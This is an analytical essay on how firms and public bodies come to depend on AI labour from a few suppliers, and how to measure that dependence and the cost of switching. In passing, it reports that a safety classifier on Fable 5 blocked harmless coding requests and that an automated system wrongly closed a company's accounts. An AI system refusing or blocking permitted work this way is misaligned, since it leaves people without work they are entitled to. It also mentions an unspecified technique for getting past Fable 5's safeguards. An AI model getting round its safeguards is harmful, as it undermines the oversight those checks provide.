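# Institutional dependence on AI labour and the bargaining power it creates

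## What AI labour is and who supplies it

Firms, public bodies and armed forces increasingly hand work to AI systems that a few companies develop and run. Belo, an Argentine financial-technology company, is a small example. On 17 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, closed more than 60 accounts that Belo's staff used in their daily work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic told Belo by email that its automated systems had detected many signs of a usage policy breach and that its team had reviewed them, but it did not name the breach. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, wrote on X that the staff had lost their connections to other programs, their saved instructions and their conversation histories, and that they could appeal only through an online form. The closure lasted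 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo kept its staff, computers and money during that time, but the staff had arranged their work around an AI system they could no longer use. Molina attributed the closure to a false positive, meaning that a detection system had apparently flagged an innocent customer.

AI labour is work AI systems do that an employer would otherwise hire people to do. Buyers pay for it by the task, the hour, the seat (a fixed fee for each user) or the token (a small unit of text). The word "institution" here covers all these buyers, who include firms, hospitals, universities, government departments and armies.

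Some institutions measure this labour by the number of people needed to do the same work. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, said in late 2025 that its customer-service system could do the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). OpenAI's technology powers the system (Fortune, 2024). The figure is Klarna's own and does not measure what Klarna would lose without the system. Klarna has scaled back its plans to replace human agents.

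An AI agent is a model that can use tools and act over many steps. Unlike ordinary software, it receives a goal and works out at least some of the steps itself. A payroll program also replaces labour, since it does sums that clerks once did, but a programmer fixes its steps in advance and they stay the same until someone installs a new version. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes the agent's cycle in software engineering: it analyses the requirements, draws up a plan, writes code, tests it, and decides from the results what to do next. People still set the goals and limits, and they remain responsible.

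The best models now outperform most specialists at some tasks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5, which the company has released only to selected partners, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also expects agents to take on AI development. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets AI that improves AI as the core of the filing's business plan. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

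### The supply chain

The supply chain begins with advanced chips, a market Nvidia dominates. Cloud companies, the largest being Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing. Developers use it to train models. They design the architecture, assemble the data and pay for very long computations. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) finds concentration at the stages after chips too.

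Running a trained model is called "inference", and the companies that do it for customers are operators. An institution's programs send requests over the internet through an API, a standard interface between programs, and the operator's machines return the model's answers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe how the roles of developer and operator overlap. Google develops models and runs them in its own cloud. Anthropic sells Claude directly and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Specialists such as Together AI and Groq mostly run models that other companies have developed. An institution's supplier is the developer or operator it buys from.

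Some institutions also go through an aggregator. OpenRouter, the leading one, offers hundreds of models through a single interface and takes a fee of about 5%. It can send each request to whichever operator is cheapest or fastest at the time, and customers can name a second model to use if the first fails. This makes it easier to change operators, but it gives customers less protection against the developer, since several operators may all be selling the same model with that developer's permission.

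Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model developers on OpenRouter at the beginning of 2025 and 85 by early December. The number of companies running models there rose from 27 to 90 over the same period. Most of the new developers publish their models for others to run, and the number of developers that keep their models closed hardly changed.

Far fewer developers make the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Elon Musk's xAI also trains frontier models, and for part of 2025 its models had the largest share of use on OpenRouter. But Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, knew of no technology company that used them for serious work in May 2026. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, reported that Mistral, the French company that Europeans often name as their champion, still trailed the Americans in June. An institution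 that needs the most capable model therefore has about three developers to choose from, all of them American, while one that can use a less capable model has dozens.

### Tokens, and open against closed models

Operators meter most of this work in tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and operators quote prices per million. Demirer and colleagues explain why prices differ by type of token. Prompt tokens, the text that the institution sends, are fairly cheap because the model processes them in a single pass. Completion tokens, the text that the model writes, cost more because the model produces them one after another. Reasoning tokens, the working that some models do before they answer, cost the most. Text that an institution sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, can be stored temporarily in a cache and costs the least to reuse.

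If an operator charged a hypothetical $2 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million completion tokens, a customer reply that required the model to read 3,000 tokens and write 400 would cost one cent. Agents make the bill larger and harder to predict because they may take many steps on one task, and each step uses tokens. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes points to this growth in tokens per task as a source of the company's revenue.

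Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and whoever controls them decides who may run the model. The developer of a closed model shares the weights only with operators it chooses. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware and a suitable licence can run a copy. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of their models, and OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025. More than 20 operators run some of the popular open-weight models, and competition among them pushes prices down to about a tenth of those for closed models of similar measured ability.

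The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, which matters more for bargaining than the price. An institution that runs one on its own machines needs nobody's continuing consent, provided the licence holds, but it does need the machines and people to maintain them. Critics of Belo had told Molina to run his own models, but Tom's Hardware said that the infrastructure is a burden and that Claude was well ahead in programming and automation.

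### How this supply differs from goods and from staff

A company that buys labour from a closed model owns nothing it could keep using after a dispute with the supplier, as it could with a machine. Each answer has to be computed on someone else's hardware, so the supply can also run short without any dispute. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not have enough computing to serve its customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to eightyfold. Customers faced usage limits, which were tighter at peak hours, and some on the $20 monthly plan lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, days after subscribing. Anthropic then rented a whole data centre with over 220,000 processors from Musk's SpaceX and doubled one of the main limits. The limits and their easing are on record, but Gergely only suspects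 that the shortage also explains why Claude Code had become worse and why Anthropic had closed some corporate accounts.

The supplier can also change how the model behaves. Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of the model behind Mythos 5, went back on sale on 1 July 2026 after a suspension. It had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests for dangerous content. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped a known way round the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead and the user is notified. An institution that had tested Fable 5 in early June would therefore have got a somewhat different system under the same name in July. The public had an interest in the stricter screening, but it also inconvenienced customers who wrote ordinary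 code.

The suspension shows that every customer of an AI model can lose it at once, which has no close parallel among human staff. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. It cited national security, as officials had learned of a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaw narrow and argued that other public models could do the same things, but it complied. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, and no aggregator could have restored it.

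Most customers waited nearly three weeks. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's other models stayed available. This must have reduced the disruption, especially for work that had moved to the new model only days before. The alarm was greatest abroad. Birchall put Anthropic's business customers at over 300,000 and quoted Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, describing an American cut-off as a possibility that "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend".

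*Withdrawal* is a useful name for any case in which a supplier ends, suspends or cuts back the AI labour it provides, whatever the reason. The reasons have included a mistaken flag at Belo, a shortage of computing in the spring and a government order in June.

### Dependence, switching cost, outside option and hold-up

*Dependence* is how much an institution would lose, and for how long, if its supply of AI labour stopped. An institution can use a lot of AI labour without depending on it much. A hospital that uses a model for a few minutes each night to put urgent scans at the top of the list may lose more from a stoppage than a marketing department that generates thousands of drafts a day. The loss depends largely on *fallback capacity*, the people, models and machines that the institution could put to work if its main supplier stopped.

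*Switching cost* is the one-off cost of moving work from one supplier to another, including the output lost during the move. At Belo it would have included rebuilding the connections and saved instructions. Keeping two suppliers makes a sudden move easier, but Molina pointed out that it also requires extra training and splits conversation histories between two systems.

An *outside option* is the best result a party can get by leaving the deal for good. For an institution, this may be a rival's model, an open-weight model on its own machines, or human staff. Athey and Scott Morton show how the option of employing people limits the price of AI. In their model, one foreign company supplies all AI, and firms choose between paying its fees and employing people. The supplier cannot charge so much that hiring people becomes cheaper, and the cost of hiring them depends on what they could earn elsewhere.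 A monopolist typically sets its fee at that limit. Real institutions can also turn to rival developers, which should keep fees lower, at least where a rival's model can do the job.

*Hold-up* means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. Suppose an insurer spends a year fitting its claims process to one model and dismisses the staff who did the work. At renewal, the supplier can raise its price by almost as much as switching suppliers would cost the insurer, even if rivals would have matched the old price a year earlier. Belo's loss of access to Claude showed that it depended on the model, but this was not hold-up, because Anthropic did not use that dependence to demand anything.

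*Bargaining power* is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more without a deal. It therefore depends as much on what the supplier would lose as on what the institution would lose.

### What suppliers stand to lose

Anthropic's S-1 gives an unusually clear view of one supplier's position. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its customers have committed to much less. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time, and that a slowdown in demand would squeeze the company's margins badly. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from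 Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, used the same filing to warn buyers about the risk of relying on a single vendor. The two readings are compatible, because a customer may be free to leave under its contract and still find leaving expensive.

Anthropic could not survive in its present form without its large customers as a group, but losing an average one would barely affect it. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra, an investment-research site. The average was about $2.2 million per customer, or 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also has $131 billion on hand, which would make the loss of one customer even easier to absorb.

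A few of Anthropic's counterparties are large enough to matter individually. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and resell its models, and Google also develops competing frontier models. The US government is both a customer and a regulator, and it has used both positions. Four months before the June order, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the terms of military use.

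## How to measure how far an institution relies on AI labour

Outsiders can use Anthropic's filing to estimate what the company would lose if its customers left. An institution has to estimate for itself what it would lose by leaving. The statistics newspapers quote most often, on how many businesses use AI, are of little help with this.

### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of how many businesses used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of businesses said yes in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, and 25.0%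 in the two weeks to 1 November. Between those dates, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

An earlier change of wording had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it began asking about any business function, measured adoption nearly doubled to 18%, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The result also depends on who is asked. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) estimated that about 18% of firms but 41% of workers used AI in late 2025. The gap is partly because large firms use AI more and employ more people. But some staff also use AI that their employer hasn't formally adopted, and a manager filling in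 a survey may not know about them.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, counts businesses' payments for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that 56.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product or service in October 2026. These businesses are Ramp's own customers, not a sample of all American firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) adds that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI built into other software. The index also doesn't measure how heavily a business uses what it pays for. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from asking 1,719 people about their own organisations, over a third of which had revenue above $1 billion.

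All these surveys classify a business as either a user or a non-user, so an insurer that uses a model to polish its newsletter counts the same as one that uses a model to settle most of its claims. Measures of depth show how much users differ. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census Bureau data, finds that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer functions.

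Spending is a better measure of dependence than a yes or no, but still a poor one. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month. When prices fall, an institution can hand over more work while its bill shrinks. Total spending also doesn't show how badly an institution needs the work done. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. But a dollar of AI labour in customer support may be much harder to do without, because a customer whose card has stopped working abroad needs an answer immediately, while programmers can often put off a day's work.

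Anthropic's Economic Index examines the work people give to Claude. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations with Claude, including those in its Cowork product, and requests that customers' programs sent through the API. It also surveyed about 9,700 users, roughly half of whom said that AI could already handle at least half of their tasks, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). These answers are opinions about what AI could do, and they come from people who already use Claude. Anthropic's September 2025 report bears more directly on dependence. It found that 77% of business use through the API handed the whole task to the model, compared with about half of use in its chat product. When a program sends the request, there may be no person involved who could take the task back.

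Employees still seem to start and supervise most AI work at businesses. Stevens (2026) infers this in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* from Sunday's share of weekly token use, which fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of card transactions. If he is right, somebody will usually notice when the AI stops and know what it was doing, but that doesn't establish whether they could do the work themselves, or how fast.

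### An inventory of dependence

An institution can estimate its dependence by listing every function in which AI does some of the work. Invoices will not reveal all of them, because of the free tools and built-in features that Ramp's index also misses, so somebody has to ask the staff. For each function, the list should record:

1. the share of the work that AI does, in units the function already counts, such as claims or calls;
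2. the harm per day if the AI labour stops, in money where possible;
3. how long the function can go without it before harm starts;
4. how long it takes to get another way of working running;
5. which other functions share its supplier, or use the same model through a different supplier.

The second, third and fourth entries give a rough estimate of the loss from a stoppage of any length. If missed work cannot be made up later, as when a customer calls a competitor instead, harm lasts until the AI labour returns or the replacement is running, whichever comes first. The loss is the number of days of harm multiplied by the harm per day. If the replacement is running before harm starts, the loss is zero, however much of the work AI normally does.

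Dependence is harder to measure when work queues, because the harm continues after the AI labour returns. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims every working day. AI handles 8,000 of them and staff handle 2,000, though staff could handle 3,000 with overtime. If the AI labour stops, the backlog grows by 7,000 claims a day, even with overtime, and reaches 70,000 after ten working days.

The AI labour then comes back, but it and the staff's normal hours only just keep up with the new claims. Overtime is all that reduces the pile, by 1,000 claims a day, so clearing it takes 70 working days, or 14 weeks. If the insurer can buy 20% more AI labour, it gets through another 1,600 claims a day. The pile then shrinks by 2,600 a day and is gone in about 27 days. In general:

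days to clear = (daily arrivals − daily capacity during the stoppage) × days stopped ÷ spare daily capacity afterwards

The divisor, the number of extra claims staff can process each day, is easy to overlook. Another insurer might match the first on every adoption measure, with AI also handling 80% of its claims, but have former claims handlers in other departments who could process 4,000 extra claims a day. The same stoppage would leave it with a backlog of 40,000 claims, which it would clear in ten days.

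The cost of a backlog depends on when lateness begins to matter. Suppose the first insurer promises a decision within five working days, takes claims in order of arrival, and pays $10 for each one it decides late. After a seven-day stoppage, 49,000 claims are waiting, but no customer waits longer than 4.9 days and the insurer pays nothing. After a ten-day stoppage, the longest wait is seven days and about 229,000 claims miss the deadline, most of which arrived after the AI labour came back. The insurer then pays $2.3 million. Buying 20% more AI labour for the recovery would cut the number of late claims to about 105,000 and save some $1.2 million, which is roughly what the supplier could charge for the extra capacity if nobody else had any to sell. If the stoppage hit all the supplier's customers, the supplier might have no extra capacity to sell, because they would all be trying to catch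 up at once.

The whole inventory for this insurer might look like this, with every figure invented:

| Function | Share done by AI | Days until harm starts | Days until another way is running | Harm | Model | Loss in a ten-day stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handling | 80% | 7 | 60 | $10 per late claim | A | $2.3 million |
| Fraud screening | 95% | 0 | 1 | $150,000 a day | A | $150,000 |
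| Customer chat | 60% | 0 | 2 | $40,000 a day | A, through another operator | $80,000 |
| Marketing drafts | 90% | 20 | 5 | $5,000 a day | B | None |

Fraud screening relies on AI more than any other function here, but withdrawing the AI would cause little loss because an old rules-based program can take over within a day.

The model column shows that three of the four functions would fail together if developer A withdrew its model, even though the insurer buys it from two companies. The backup plans for those functions may then rely on the same people, so the rows can no longer be assessed separately. For example, if the plan for customer chat is for claims staff to answer the telephones in their overtime, the claims backlog grows by another 1,000 for every day they do so.

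Few large companies seem to have such a list. IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports on an early 2026 survey of 1,000 senior executives, most of them at large enterprises. Only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. IBM's press release, *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026), said that the other 91% did not fully understand them. That is a harsh description, since it would include executives whose understanding was merely good. Having several suppliers doesn't prove that a company planned it that way, either. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* notes that 73% of the executives called their AI environments intentionally multi-vendor, but the study attributed the variety largely to business units making their own decisions.

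In the same survey, 81% said that a seven-day outage at a primary AI vendor would have a severe or critical impact, and 56% said that moving core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months. These are estimates, and most respondents admit that they don't fully know what they depend on. Some have relevant experience, since respondents reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the past two years. IBM sells remedies for this problem, and its report recommends one of them, IBM Sovereign Core. The report's headline result, that the companies with the most control protect 55% more of their profit from disruption, is based on expected downtime losses rather than a comparison of real outages. The survey is decent evidence that executives are worried, but it is a poor guide to the losses a stoppage would cause.

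### What happened when people lost access

Better evidence would come from taking AI away and watching what people do. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind in South Korea with ten frequent users of language models, six of them students. The participants agreed to stop using the models for four consecutive working days, wrote at least five diary entries a day, and then gave interviews of about an hour.

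Participants put some tasks off until the study was over, dropped others, and accepted lower standards in some. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several had misjudged how long their work would take without help, and a private tutor rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Participants disliked asking colleagues for help because they had got used to asking a model and assumed people would find it a burden, although two found human help more useful when they got it. Participants also understood their own work better and felt more strongly that it was theirs.

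The participants did not know how much the models had been speeding them up, so an inventory entry based on a manager's guess about how staff would cope is likely to be too optimistic. The study does not provide a better estimate because the researchers did not measure output. They also picked people who scored as dependent. The participants knew that the models would be back on the fifth day and could choose whether to take part. One student said that she would have stayed out if a coding assignment had been due that week, so the study probably missed the worst cases. Ten people are also too few to rule out common problems. Even in a random sample of ten, a problem that none of them had could still affect a quarter of the population.

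The largest removal of AI so far happened in Italy in the spring of 2023, when a ban made ChatGPT unavailable there for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the work of developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the four days before the ban began and the four days after. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced developers did slightly better without ChatGPT.

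Four days is a short time in software, where a piece of work may take weeks to appear. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over four months, comparing Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, 88,022 people in all. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, on a measure that combines new projects, saved changes and proposed contributions. That average covers everyone active on the site, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who had must have been larger. The two results are compatible, because in the first few days people could finish what they had already started.

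Both papers describe conditions that are now out of date. ChatGPT was a few months old when Italy lost access to it, and the developers lost only a tool that answered questions. Employers had not yet cut jobs or rebuilt processes around it, and every developer could still write code the way they had the previous autumn. If an insurer lost the AI handling 80% of its claims, it would lose most of its workforce for that function. Nobody has published measurements of a removal on that scale.

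### Whether people could still do the work

How long an institution would need to switch to another way of working depends on its staff, who can lose skills they do not use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in experienced specialists.

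Workers who rely on AI may also never develop some skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster and averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. That may be why Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite in Italy, where developers took up fewer new programming languages while ChatGPT was unavailable. But developers can take up a language without mastering it, because a model can write code in a language its user barely knows.

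Even a small loss of skill can add weeks to the time needed to clear a backlog. Suppose the insurer's staff, who now see only the difficult claims, have become a fifth slower at the routine ones. They then process 800 claims a day in overtime instead of 1,000. The backlog after ten days is only slightly larger, at 72,000 claims instead of 70,000, but clearing it takes 90 working days instead of 70.

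An institution can also lose capacity because it no longer employs people who can do the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reported in October that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that does not prove the chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs. An employer might therefore be able to rehire some of them, but not within a ten-day stoppage.

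Evidence on whether firms that adopt AI employ fewer people is mixed. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, matched spending and workforce records for more than 21,000 American firms and found that those adopting AI increased employment by 10%, entry-level jobs included. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, and a larger workforce does not necessarily include more people who can do the AI's work. In *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies told Anthropic that there had been few layoffs but less hiring. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds AI-related job cuts at only 2% of American firms overall, but they were more common at firms that used AI in more functions. So institutions that would have the most AI work to replace in a stoppage may also have the fewest people to do it.

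Anthropic is an extreme case. By August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even its non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company was also filling a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior staff. Its employees could not do all the work their agents do, though they might well choose to abandon much of it.

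However, there is evidence that AI still cannot do some jobs well enough for people to stop doing them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. Where an employer insists on that standard, people still have to redo or finish the work, which keeps them in practice, so losing the AI would slow them down but not stop them. The same is not true of routine claims, where the standard is lower and easier to check. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one of Epoch's more defined tasks, the analysis of a data centre. An institution can find out whether losing AI would slow its work or stop it by having a few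 staff do a week's sample of the work without AI, and counting what they finish and what they get wrong.

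## How to estimate the cost of changing supplier

An institution that loses its main AI supplier will often try another supplier's model before it turns to human workers. Most of the cost of switching comes from what the institution has built around its current model and from the checks it has to repeat. An engineer at an insurer may be able to connect a program to a different model in an afternoon, but showing that the new model handles claims as well as the old one can take months.

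The estimate should include only what the institution spends to change supplier. It should exclude money already spent on the old system, because the institution can't recover that money whether it stays or leaves. Any change in the monthly bill after the move is a running cost and belongs in a separate calculation.

### What an institution has to rebuild

The interface is usually the cheapest part to change. Each supplier expects requests in a certain format, and agents also need a format for tools, the functions a model uses to do things like look up a policy or issue a payment. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might keep customers, Narayanan and Kapur argue that routing software has largely removed the cost of changing interfaces. Switching is still easier with some formats than others. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18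 companies that host open-weight models. For a typical model, about 12 accepted requests in OpenAI's format and fewer than four accepted Anthropic's.

Instructions cost more to move because engineers write them by trial and error. If a model keeps approving claims for water damage that the policy excludes, an engineer adds a sentence forbidding it. After a year, the instructions may contain hundreds of corrections for one model's errors. Another model may not need them, or may apply them too literally and reject valid claims.

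Some institutions also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. With a closed model, the resulting parameters normally stay with the supplier. An institution that changes supplier then keeps its examples but has to pay for the training again.

Narayanan and Kapur expect the material that builds up around a model to make changing supplier harder than the model itself does. This material includes memories of earlier conversations, document indexes, and saved skills and workflows. Even where customers have a legal right to take their data with them, the new supplier's software may not be able to use an index that the old supplier's software produced. The institution would then have to build a new one from the original documents.

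Agent software controls which steps a model can take, which files and payments it can access, and when it has to ask a person. An institution that wrote this software can connect another model to it, while one that rents a finished agent has to replace the software as well as the model. Narayanan and Kapur describe an extreme case, which they call speculative, where an agent works alongside every team and picks up unwritten knowledge of how the organisation runs. The customer would have "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless it could transfer that knowledge.

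A new supplier will see confidential material, so security staff have to approve the supplier before the work can move. Klotz (2026) points out in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that a company writing software with AI reveals its source code and business logic to the supplier as well as its data. EU rules for finance, critical infrastructure and medical devices add certification and documentation requirements.

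The institution also has to retest the work, because a model that scores higher on public tests may do worse on the institution's own claims. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, as Klotz notes, so testers have to collect cases and run each one more than once. Retesting may be one reason customers in Li and colleagues' data kept using older models after better versions came out, though the study did not test that explanation.

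The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. People who have worked with a model for a year know what it tends to get wrong, and with a new model they will check the wrong things for a while. Some also become attached to a model's manner. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested at losing it.

A careful institution keeps the old system running alongside the new model until staff have found the new model's faults. During that time it pays two suppliers, and people have to examine the cases where the two systems disagree. This takes them away from their usual work, so the institution also loses output.

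### What executives expect, and what happened to those who tried

Many executives think they could change AI vendors quickly. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs. In January and February 2026, Zapier surveyed 542 American executives and decision-makers whose organisations were paying at least one AI vendor. Of these, 89% believed they could change vendors within four weeks, including 41% who expected to need two to five working days and 13% who expected to need only one.

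Of the respondents, 66% had already tried to move between AI platforms. Among those, 42% said the move had gone smoothly, and 58% said it had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected. About 38% of the whole sample therefore reported a difficult move.

These results don't strictly contradict each other. A move can take twice the expected effort and still be over within a month, and Zapier counted such moves together with failures. It also didn't report how large the moves were. Most executives in IBM's survey expected a much longer move, probably because IBM asked about core AI systems, while changing vendor could mean cancelling a few chat subscriptions.

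Zapier also asked what would happen if the main AI vendor's services ended the next day. Only 6% could stop without interruption and 20% would lose some efficiency, while 47% said at least one key function would stop working properly. The other 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. Overall, 81% were at least a little concerned about depending on particular vendors, including 29% who were very concerned. Their most common worries were moving data and relying too much on one vendor (46% each), followed by declining quality (44%), poor integration with existing tools (42%) and sudden price rises (41%). When Zapier asked what vendors could do about lock-in, 30% chose clearer prices, features and contract terms, and 26% chose easier data transfers.

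Of the organisations, 47% had a team for managing AI vendors, 44% used several vendors and 42% had contingency plans. Zapier sells tools for switching between models and recommends them throughout the article, so it benefits if readers conclude that switching is hard without help. The answers from people who had tried to switch vendors are still better evidence than the forecasts, because they describe something that happened.

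### Lock-in or free choice

Usage records don't rely on executives' guesses. In a December 2025 working paper, Demirer and colleagues examined how firms used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model, although the share using several rose from about 25% to 50% over the two years. Most firms that used several models still used one of them for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues infer that these firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

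The Azure figures count models, not suppliers, and OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm that used two OpenAI models therefore counts as a user of several models even if OpenAI was its only supplier, while a firm that bought one OpenAI model from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon counts as a user of one. The 2026 version by Demirer and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract does not mention the finding about single-model firms.

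The concentration could reflect lock-in, with firms trying other models and then returning to the one their systems fit. Prices seem to support this, since closed models still handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter even though open-weight models of similar measured ability were about 90% cheaper. According to the working paper's introduction, the open-weight share was consistently below 30%, but in its weekly figures the share rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

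Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found a similar puzzle among closed models. In the spring of 2025, OpenRouter's customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 per million prompt tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a programming test. Customers may have been locked in, or Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure. Google was also still limiting use of the new Gemini model.

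The rapid turnover of leading models on OpenRouter suggests that switching costs are low, since high costs would probably keep leaders in place longer. The leading model usually held its place for only a few months. The ten most used models of December 2025 processed around 60% of the tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Fradkin found that demand for a new model jumped and then settled within weeks. On this reading, a firm concentrates its work on one model because it suits the work best, and will leave when a better one appears.

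But a customer can change models without changing suppliers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals' models barely changed. Market shares can also change without any customer switching. If a supplier has 100 customers and another 100 arrive and choose its rival, its share falls from 100% to 50% although it has lost nobody. Daily use of OpenRouter rose about fivefold between January and April 2025, so new use could have changed shares in this way. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies that have chosen a service built for easy switching, so they are a poor guide to what changing supplier would cost an insurer.

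Records that followed the same firms across all their suppliers, task by task, could show whether customers stay with a model because of switching costs or because of its quality or price. New customers have nothing to move, so researchers could compare their choices with those of established customers who have similar work. If new customers chose a newer model while established ones stayed with an older one, switching costs would be the likely reason. If both groups chose the same model, its quality or price would be a better explanation. It would also help to know how many customers leave after a supplier raises its price, and how long they take.

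One result from Demirer and colleagues comes close to such a test. When hosts of the same open-weight model charged different prices, a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. Customers who could switch freely between identical services should respond far more strongly. However, hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chose the host for customers.

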